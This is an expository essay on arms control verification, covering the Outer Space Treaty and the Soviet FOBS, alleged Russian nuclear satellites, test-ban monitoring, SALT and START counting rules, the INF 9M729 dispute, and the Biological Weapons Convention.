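The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1967. The first dispute over Article IV began on 3 November, when McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a fractional orbital bombardment system, or FOBS. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres and then falls towards its target. A FOBS missile puts its warhead into orbit about 160 kilometres up, and a braking rocket brings the warhead down before it completes one orbit.

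The low path would take the warhead under some early-warning radars, and the defender could not tell where it would land until the braking rocket fired, about three minutes before impact. To gain this surprise, the Soviet Union accepted a smaller warhead and much worse accuracy. American planners had considered a similar weapon some years earlier and rejected it.

A FOBS missile is physically close to both a permitted missile and a forbidden satellite. The speed needed to stay in a circular orbit is

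v = √(GM/r)

where GM is the Earth's gravitational constant and r the distance from the Earth's centre. At a height of 160 kilometres this is about 7.8 kilometres per second, and a full circuit takes about 88 minutes. That is less than a tenth faster than the 7.2 kilometres per second of a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres, and until the braking rocket fires the warhead moves exactly as a satellite would.

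A reporter asked McNamara whether the system broke the agreement on weapons in space. He answered that the Soviet Union had promised to keep warheads out of "full orbit", and that this orbit was fractional. Memos in the same White House file show that officials disagreed about this explanation. Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the president's space council, pointed out the next day that Article IV does not contain the words "full orbit". A spacecraft is in orbit, he wrote, once it has the height and speed to complete a revolution, even if its owner brings it down early. On Welsh's reading, an armed FOBS would violate the treaty within minutes of launch.

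Spurgeon Keeny, of the National Security Council staff, replied that the negotiators had wanted to stop states from stationing weapons overhead in peacetime as a threat. They had deliberately avoided the question of missiles that pass through space in wartime, and he thought FOBS belonged with those. Welsh was right about the physics, and Keeny's account of the treaty's purpose is plausible, so the text was ambiguous. But neither man thought the Soviet tests violated the treaty, because there was no evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads.

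In guidance sent to all American diplomatic posts on 10 November, the State Department said that the treaty did not prohibit developing space weapons or deploying them at ground installations. It added that even a FOBS test with a live warhead would be lawful, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

Keeny had noticed a weakness in this position. The same Soviet system could clearly send a payload around the Earth several times, and by stressing the difference between fractional and full orbits, officials were implying that such a launch would violate the treaty, when it would do so only if the payload was nuclear. Keeny did not think the government had worked out what to do about a multiple-orbit launch without evidence of a warhead, and he advised colleagues to play the point down.

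The United States had at least known that the weapon was being developed. American experts had tracked eleven launches since September 1966 in which the Soviet Union tried to bring a payload down within one orbit, according to Time's *The Space Bomb* (1967). But in August 1967 the United States had no means of detecting an actual attack and did not expect a suitable satellite until 1970, according to the archive's introduction to Hughes (1967), in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*. By November McNamara could cite a new type of radar that had entered service within the previous 60 days and would give about fifteen minutes' notice.

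The Soviet Union first deployed the missiles in 1968, according to the Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*. They stood in launchers on the ground, so this too was lawful on the American reading. Article IV limits where a nuclear weapon may be, not what its owner is able to do with it, so the Soviet Union was able to field a capability to send nuclear weapons into orbit, at least briefly, while complying with the treaty at every step.

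### SALT II moves the line

The United States and the Soviet Union closed this gap in SALT II, their 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons. Article IX forbade them to develop, test or deploy systems for placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The agreement also required the Soviet Union to eliminate 12 of its 18 FOBS launchers and allowed it to convert the other six for testing other missiles.

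The change made verification much easier. Under Article IV, American officials who saw a payload come down after most of an orbit had to determine whether it had carried a warhead. Under SALT II, the flight itself would have been evidence of a violation, and the United States had already shown in 1966 and 1967 that it could observe such flights.

SALT II never entered into force, though both governments said for some years that they would respect it. The Soviet Union retired its last FOBS missiles in 1983. The new rule was probably not the only reason, since the introduction to Hughes connects their retirement with the American warning satellites, which had removed much of the surprise. When Russia later announced the RS-28, a successor to the missile that FOBS was based on, the State Department did not allege a violation of Article IV. The Space Review attributes this partly to the precedent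 the Johnson administration set in 1967.

### The alleged Russian anti-satellite weapon

On 14 February 2024 Mike Turner, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, warned publicly of a serious threat to national security. The next day the White House said that Russia was developing a space-based anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. According to the Associated Press (2025), American officials have since described a nuclear device that is meant to disable virtually every satellite in low Earth orbit at once and would violate the treaty if Russia deployed it. President Putin denied any such plan in February 2024.

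The United States and Japan then put a draft resolution to the UN Security Council. It reaffirmed Article IV, but it also urged states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit, although the treaty permits developing them. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to cover weapons of every kind in space, but it failed. The veto is therefore weak evidence that Russia intended to put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but it prevented the Council from endorsing a limit on development.

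Much of the public case concerned Cosmos-2553, a satellite Russia launched in February 2022. Russia said it was testing equipment by exposing it to radiation. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, replied in May 2024 that no other spacecraft used the region where the satellite orbited, and that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia had described. Her argument was an inference from the satellite's orbit, which anyone with good telescopes or radars could check, but it did not show that there was a weapon on board. The arms expert Pavel Podvig told Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, that the United States eventually said there was nothing nuclear on the satellite.

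The allegations became more specific in 2026. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that in June Major General Michael Traut, head of Germany's Space Command, spoke of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned of the sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites in its latest assessment of threats in space, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026).

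On 23 November three German news organisations reported that Russia had finished a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, several years earlier and stored it near Moscow. Western intelligence services had warned early that month that Russia could launch it within 60 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as an operational variant of Cosmos-2553. Russia's embassy in Berlin dismissed the reports as propaganda, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they were hardly worth taking seriously, according to Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026).

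It is hard to say how likely the launch is. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that the German stories say in different places that Russia "could" launch, that the services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. These are different claims, and the reports did not preserve the analysts' wording or level of confidence. Podvig called the evidence of a nuclear plan "extremely thin" and argued that stationing a weapon in orbit was not the best way to cause a nuclear explosion in space. The United States exploded a nuclear weapon there in 1962 without first putting it in orbit. A country with nuclear-armed missiles can already threaten satellites from the ground without breaching Article IV.

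### What others could object to before a launch

If the German reports are correct, Sputnik-S has always been lawful under Article IV. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, observes that placing the weapon in orbit would be a breach even if Russia never detonated it. Until Russia did so, other states would have little basis for complaint, and the American guidance of 1967 would support Russia's position.

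| Activity | Outer Space Treaty | SALT II, had it been in force | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and storing an armed satellite | Allowed | Forbidden | Very little |
| Orbiting a test satellite with no warhead | Allowed | Forbidden if it tested such a weapon | The launch and the orbit |
| Keeping FOBS missiles in launchers | Allowed | Forbidden, apart from the agreed treatment of old launchers | The launchers |
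| Firing an armed FOBS missile for less than one orbit | Disputed among American officials | Forbidden | The launch and the path |
| Orbiting an armed satellite | Forbidden | Forbidden | A satellite, but not its payload |

Two other rules help a little. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in space, so Russia could not lawfully test the complete weapon there. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state request consultations if it has reason to believe that a planned activity could cause harmful interference with its own activities. States that operate satellites would have good grounds to ask, since the weapon is meant to interfere with satellites. But consultation would not oblige Russia to open a warehouse to inspectors, and a government that denies having the weapon can say there is nothing to discuss.

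### How much warning a launch would give

Intelligence agencies may have had plenty of notice. Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the agency had followed Russia's intent to design such a weapon "for almost a decade", according to Worthy News' *Russia and China Are Working Toward Space-Based Weapons, US Intelligence Director Warns*. But it could assess Russia's progress more precisely "only recently", as Defence Industry Europe's *Defense Intelligence Agency assesses Russia's counterspace developments* reports. Governments can use such evidence to prepare, but because it usually comes from secret sources, they may be unable to share enough to convince other states.

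The marker the treaty relies on, deployment, would appear much later. Infrared satellites would detect the launch almost at once, and the rocket would take only about ten minutes to reach a low orbit, though a higher one might take an hour or more. According to the German reports, Sputnik-S would be operational soon afterwards. Russia also launches ordinary military satellites, so the launch would not look like a violation to anyone who did not already know about the payload. The German research institute SWP (2025) writes that a nuclear charge on a satellite cannot be recognised from outside before it explodes. Another spacecraft might detect some radiation at close range, but the treaty gives nobody the right to inspect a satellite this way.

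In December 2026 Russia told the United Nations that it would stop reporting its military satellites (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires states to report each satellite's orbit and general function. These reports are brief and do not reveal payloads, and other countries can track the satellites themselves. But Stewart's argument about Cosmos-2553 relied on a stated purpose that did not fit the orbit, and without a stated purpose it is harder to compare declared and actual behaviour.

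McNamara tolerated weak verification because he assumed that a useful violation would take dozens of warheads. That reasoning no longer applies to a weapon of this kind, since a single one could do enormous damage to satellites. In a study that Cole cites, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Princeton modelled a one-megaton explosion about 480 kilometres above the South Atlantic and found that radiation could disable about 98% of the modelled satellites within a week. Meduza reports that American intelligence sees virtually no effective way to counter an armed satellite once it is in orbit. Any useful response would therefore have to come before the launch, when Russia would not yet have violated Article IV.

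## Nuclear and missile tests as evidence of a fielded weapon

The Outer Space Treaty lets a state finish and store an orbital weapon before other states have grounds to object. An agreement that limits tests can give them grounds earlier, because testing usually comes before a weapon enters service. Full tests are also hard to hide. Seismometers can detect a large underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and radars and satellites can track a long-range missile in flight.

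A country could skip testing, but armed forces rarely want to rely on a complex, untested weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) argues that without a test, even an experienced nuclear state cannot be fully confident that a new warhead design works.

The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 is the best-known exception. It worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another so that together they could sustain a chain reaction. Its designers had tested the gun and measured the uranium's behaviour separately, and they had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so they did without a full test. They were less sure of their plutonium bomb, in which explosives had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides, so they exploded one in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima.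 South Africa later built six gun-type bombs, also without a full test. The lack of a test is therefore good evidence that a country has no new compact warhead, but weak evidence that it has no bomb at all.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The inspections were meant to detect underground explosions, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. As Daley points out, neither number came from a technical calculation.

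A made-up example shows why no calculation could have settled how many inspections to allow. Suppose seismologists record 70 unexplained tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections would have a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and three would have a 20% chance. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. But someone would still have to decide whether a 42% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating, and whether the extra inspections justified the risk of revealing information about Soviet military sites.

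The two governments also disagreed about what inspection was for. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States considered promises to disarm empty without adequate control. The Soviet Union considered inspection of military activities before anyone had disarmed to be espionage.

The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. It did not ban underground tests, so both countries could go on developing warheads.

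### The comprehensive ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removed that exception. Its first article, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Kimball (2026) explains in *The CTBT at 30* that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, which diplomats call the zero-yield standard.

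Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If k stays at 0.9, one initial fission leads to about ten in all, or 1/(1 − k), and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, each generation is larger than the last, and the hundredth, which comes about a millionth of a second after the first, has nearly 14,000 fissions.

Experiments with k below one are called subcritical, and the nuclear powers regard them as permitted under the test-ban treaty. Scientists use chemical explosives to compress plutonium and study how it behaves. The United States conducted 28 such experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. It combines the results with computer simulations and data from old tests to check that its existing warheads still work. Reaching Critical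 Will, a disarmament group, considers it unfortunate that the treaty allows such research on nuclear weapons.

The threshold between subcritical and supercritical tests, k = 1, is exact in physics but very hard to detect from outside. A "hydronuclear" test, in which k rises slightly above one for an instant, can release less energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Kimball suggests measuring the neutrons from each experiment, which would show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself.

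The CTBTO runs an international network that monitors for larger explosions. The network measures vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. In February 2026, 307 of its planned 337 facilities were operating. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes of TNT (0.5 kilotons), roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

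The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force, which requires all 44 listed states to ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, practised an inspection in Namibia. Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with Floyd, describes how the organisers placed fake evidence in the field while some participants played the inspectors and others the inspected state.

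### Accusations below the detection limit

Recent accusations of secret testing all concern explosions too small for the network to identify. In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had broken the zero-yield standard at its Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya. The State Department repeated the charge but admitted that it did not know how many self-sustaining tests, "if any", Russia had conducted, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. A later US report nevertheless stated as fact that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", according to the association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

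The case against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, said China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by decoupling, or exploding the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the vibrations. Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time.

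Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave an exact time and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd (2026) then said that the network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below its limit, and that nobody could determine their cause from these data alone. For comparison, *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for China's known tests in the 1990s.

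*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports an independent analysis by NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation. An explosion pushes outwards and mainly produces compressional waves, while the sliding rock in an earthquake usually produces strong shear waves. The signal from the region of China's Lop Nur test site had strong compressional waves. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. accusation of a nuclear test.

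A rough calculation shows how many explanations fit the signal. For an explosion packed tightly in hard rock, seismologists often use

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. A magnitude of 2.75 gives about 5 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which put the effect of decoupling in rock at a factor of 20 to 40. A decoupled explosion could therefore have been between about 110 and 220 tonnes. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so these figures are only approximate.

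The difference matters, because a larger test can teach weapon designers more. The National Academies' report listed what each range of yields would be useful for:

| Yield | What a test could help with | Can the international network identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Just above a self-sustaining reaction | Safety, computer models and some simple fission designs | No |
| Up to 100 tonnes | Safety and low-yield fission weapons | Not reliably |
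| 100 tonnes to 1 kiloton | Better implosion designs and trials of compact weapons | From about 500 tonnes, if not decoupled |

Seismologists can detect smaller explosions at sites where they have records of earlier ones. Liang quotes an estimate from two experts at an American weapons laboratory that the network could detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at such sites. Detecting an explosion does not show whether it was nuclear. Kimball argues that tests below 10 tonnes offer experienced nuclear states little or no help in designing new warheads. If the 2020 event was a 5-tonne nuclear explosion, it broke the zero-yield standard but probably did little to improve China's arsenal.

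China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had promised in October 2025. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, relied on Floyd's first statement, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, took the accusation seriously because China had been very active at Lop Nur for years. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he thought China might want lower-yield weapons for a limited war, or new designs for hypersonic weapons.

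The two governments discussed the matter privately in September, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that China had first suggested visits to each other's nuclear laboratories. The United States set off a large underground chemical explosion on 30 September to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

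Kimball cites an internal document in which the National Nuclear Security Administration still plans to carry out Trump's order before the end of 2028. A simple explosion to send a political signal would take 6 to 10 months to prepare, while tests for a new type of weapon might take up to 60 months.

### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher (1999) argues in *The politics of verification*, a history of test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable opinion, but governments decide politically how much of the remaining risk to accept. The disputes of 1963 and 2026 both fit this argument. Daley takes decoupling as one example from this history. The technique was real, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the cavity and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go well for the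 cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the deception would be and the consequences of being caught.

*The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article with the same title as Gallagher's later book, goes further and accuses opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw. It argues that the main obstacle was that several administrations did not want to stop testing.

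Better instruments would not remove the need for judgement. By the formula above, lowering the detection limit by one unit of magnitude would reveal explosions about twenty times smaller. It would also pick up about ten times as many earthquakes, and analysts would have to explain each one or accept more false alarms. The evidence still limits the room for disagreement. Nobody seriously disputed North Korea's larger tests, and the argument over whether the network is adequate now mostly concerns explosions of less than half a kiloton. A government can reasonably accept the present network if it believes such tests are nearly useless, but not if it expects them to produce new warheads.

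### Counting missiles by their tests

Treaties on long-range missiles used tests differently. From the 1970s many missiles carried several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads were on the missile inside each one. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type as having multiple warheads once a country had flight-tested that type with them.

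Suppose a country has 300 missiles of one type. It has tested the type with six warheads, but only 100 carry six and the other 200 carry one each. Under SALT II, all 300 would count against the limit of 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The country could then have 520 more such launchers, rather than the 720 it could have if only the 100 counted.

START, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, went further by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile. If the number for this type were six, the 300 missiles would count as 1,800 warheads towards a limit of 4,900 for ballistic missiles, although they carried only 800. START also let inspectors look under the nose cones of a few missiles each year to check that none carried more than its assigned number.

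These rules overcounted by design. Every such error counted against the missile's owner, and the other side no longer had to find out what each missile carried. A country could have cheated by fitting multiple warheads to a type of missile it had never tested with them, but its commanders would then have relied on a release mechanism that had never worked in flight.

SALT II also allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than 5% in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it could send towards a target). For example, if the old missile's throw-weight was 1,000 kilograms, a successor was new if its throw-weight was below 950 or above 1,050.

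The rule soon led to a dispute. The Soviet Union declared one new missile, the SS-24, and described another, the SS-25, as a modernised version of the much older SS-13. The Reagan administration concluded that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by well over the 5% allowed. The Soviet government replied that the Americans had the wrong figure for the SS-13. Observing SS-25 flight tests could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the SS-13's throw-weight.

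Much of the evidence on throw-weight came from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Dividing the engine's thrust by the acceleration it produces gives the mass it is pushing. If a thrust of 100,000 newtons produces an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, the mass is 2,000 kilograms, and if it produces only 40, the mass is 2,500. SALT II banned encrypting this data where that would hinder verification, but the two sides argued about which data the ban covered. START required them to broadcast all of it unencrypted, with narrow exceptions, and to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. New START reduced the exchange to at most five flights a year and expired in February 2026.

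### The 9M729

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned its parties from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft, which a developer could test from a fixed launcher on land.

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* states that Russia used the treaty's exception for testing naval missiles from fixed launchers on land to disguise a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The first flight would have been lawful for a naval missile, and the second for a short-range missile. If both flights used the same missile, Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile that could fly a forbidden distance.

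That conclusion depends on the missile being the same. Russia was testing similar, permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it expected them to provide cover. He did not say publicly how American intelligence knew that the missile was the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States privately gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, among other details.

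Russia denied any violation. Coats said that it acknowledged the missile only after the United States had published its name. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* dates that publication to November 2017. Russia then maintained that the missile's range was below the limit. NATO's members endorsed the American conclusion in December 2018. At a briefing the following month, the Russian military displayed a missile container and launcher and gave the range as 480 kilometres. A reader's comment on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) notes that the briefing did not address the flights from a fixed launcher. That omission weakens the denial, because those flights were the main evidence about range and showing the outside of a container could not rebut it.

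The tests gave years of warning, but the United States needed most of that time to interpret them. Flights began in the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and declared a violation in 2014, and by late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that the delay may have occurred because analysts disagreed about the range or because the early flights stayed below 500 kilometres.

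Kristensen stresses in *The INF Crisis* that a test launch of a banned missile would violate the treaty whether or not Russia deployed it. The treaty banned production and flight tests but did not mention research or design. The United States relied on this in December 2017, when it began research on its own ground-launched intermediate-range missile and held that the work was lawful as long as it did not build or fly one. By the same reasoning, the secret design work that Coats traced to the mid-2000s did not in itself violate the treaty.

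The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew. Sixteen days later, the United States flew a ground-launched version of the Tomahawk, a naval cruise missile, more than 500 kilometres. The test came so quickly because the missile already existed. Even with a proven missile, the army did not have a unit that could begin to use it until late 2022, more than three years after the flight, when it received its first battery of launchers.

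### From a successful test to a weapon in service

Some tested weapons never enter service, and others do so only years later. The United States flight-tested a small mobile intercontinental missile, the Midgetman, in 1989 and 1991, but cancelled it in 1992 as the Cold War ended. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but took more than a decade to develop a bomb that its aircraft could deliver. In both cases testing showed that a design could work, but an observer who took it as proof of deployment would have been wrong.

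Other tests involve weapons that have been in service for decades. The US Air Force regularly takes a Minuteman III missile from its silo and launches it from California to check that the type still works. From a distance, such a flight may look much like a trial of a new missile, which is why the definition of a new type and the exchange of telemetry mattered.

A test also doesn't show how many weapons a country has or where they are. SALT II and START could count weapons partly from tests only because each side had already counted the other's silos by satellite. A cruise missile on a truck is much harder to count. Flight tests of the 9M729 could establish that Russia had broken the treaty, but the United States needed separate intelligence on production and military units to conclude that Russia had fielded the missile.

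## The biological and chemical weapons conventions: research judged by purpose and quantity

Other states can detect nuclear explosions and missile flights from a distance. Work on a biological or chemical weapon may give them nothing to detect, because the same laboratory, staff and microbes can serve a vaccine project. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whether an activity is lawful therefore depends on its purpose and on whether the amount of material fits that purpose, rather than on whether a weapon has been tested. Only the chemical convention has numerical limits and inspectors to check them.

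### What Article I forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Article I commits each party never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful ends. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use these germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

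Type and quantity are separate conditions in Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. A vaccine laboratory can justify a few grams of anthrax bacteria but not a tonne, and a strain altered to defeat the vaccine may be hard to justify in any amount. Because Article I does not list particular agents, it also covers microbes discovered or engineered after 1972. This avoided the kind of argument about future technology that later troubled the ABM Treaty, but the rule depends on purpose, which no instrument can measure.

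The ban covers development but not research. FAS's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* points out that the word "research" does not appear in Article I. Britain's 1969 draft, reproduced on the arms control website CBW Events, would have forbidden "research aimed at production" of the banned agents. The text governments agreed on in 1971 had no such clause. That text stemmed directly from a Soviet redraft, as the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that November (Hansard, 1971).

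The British clause would have been hard to enforce, because a scientist designing a filter and one designing a bomb may run the same experiment to measure how long a microbe survives in the air. Without the clause, the reach of the Biological Weapons Convention depends largely on where development begins. The parties never agreed on a starting point, whereas the chief American negotiator of the ABM Treaty told the Senate that development under that treaty began with field testing.

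Defensive work makes the distinction even harder to draw, because scientists need live germs to test vaccines, detectors and filters. In the 1990s the US Defense Department secretly assembled a small germ plant in the Nevada desert to find out how easily terrorists could build one, and the CIA made copies of a Soviet bomblet. The Clinton and Bush administrations maintained that the convention allowed such work because its aim was defensive, but critics disagreed. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, recalls that in 1989 the department described its biodefence work as unclassified and free of any weapons, "even defensive ones". It also quotes Ken Alibek, a Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States, as warning that "mimicking actual weapons" leads into "very sensitive areas".

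The Nevada plant made only harmless relatives of anthrax, so the American explanation is believable. But a foreign government that discovered the plant would have had little besides that explanation to judge it by. Scowcroft's standard for missile defence tests was whether the United States would object if it saw the Soviet Union do the same. That standard would have been awkward to apply to the Nevada plant.

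### A weapons programme inside civilian institutes

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then greatly enlarged its biological weapons programme. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, which worked largely for the defence ministry. Its institutes included Vector in Siberia and others at Obolensk and in Leningrad. They did some real medical work, which made the cover more convincing, but they also bred antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax bacteria. According to Alibek, who became its first deputy director, Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people by the late 1980s.

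A Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten 20,000-litre fermenters. Alibek said it could make some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months once ordered to mobilise, so the Soviet Union did not need a large stock there to have a weapon within reach. Breakout time depended on how fast the plant could start up, and an inspector would have learned very little about that by weighing the anthrax in its stores.

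The first strong outside evidence of the Soviet biological weapons program came from an accident. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States challenged that account in 1980, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. While the Soviet Union controlled access to the city, even dozens of deaths had not settled what the plant was doing.

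Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France, and told British intelligence what the organisation was for. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Gorbachev, who agreed to visits. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four of Biopreparat's sites. At Obolensk they saw a steel chamber built for setting off explosions, which would be useful for studying how a bomb spreads germs. At Vector a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, and more senior staff then denied it. Vector was not one of the two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, that the World Health Organization had authorised to keep the smallpox virus.

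The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, though their hosts insisted it was defensive. That December a Soviet group including Alibek toured American sites in return. Alibek later wrote that he saw no sign of an active weapons programme there. He left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the Soviet programme the same year. Russia never opened its military biological sites to foreign inspectors, and the American government still accuses it of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

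Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. Its buildings were large enough for satellites to photograph, but a legitimate drug industry also uses fermenters and high-security laboratories. The inspectors of 1991 found revealing equipment partly because an insider had told them what to look for.

### The inspection protocol

In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group to strengthen it, and by 2001 the group had a draft protocol. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants, and to accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft that July, arguing that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

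The objection that inspections would reveal both too little and too much is consistent, because a fermenter, unlike a missile silo, may show nothing about its owner's intentions and still sit among valuable trade secrets. The Soviet case supports the American objection only in part. Visits did produce evidence at Obolensk and Vector, but routine inspectors without a defector's help would probably have found less. Daley adds that the negotiations also failed over ordinary politics, including disputes about biodefence and export controls. A wish to protect secret American biodefence projects, which became public about six weeks after the rejection, may also have played a part.

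Formal discussion of verification resumed only after a review conference in 2022, for the first time in 20 years according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. The conference created a working group that decides by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed a second working group, which would consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks and investigations of suspected violations, and would report to a review conference due in 2032. Even if states had agreed to the draft, it would have led to further negotiations about inspections, not to inspections themselves. The draft also called for protecting national security and proprietary information, concerns the United States had raised in 2001.

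By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, including almost everything on what the verification talks might cover. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes that no state is bound by its agreement to any part unless all states accept the whole. The United States had questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The hardest dispute was over trade. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

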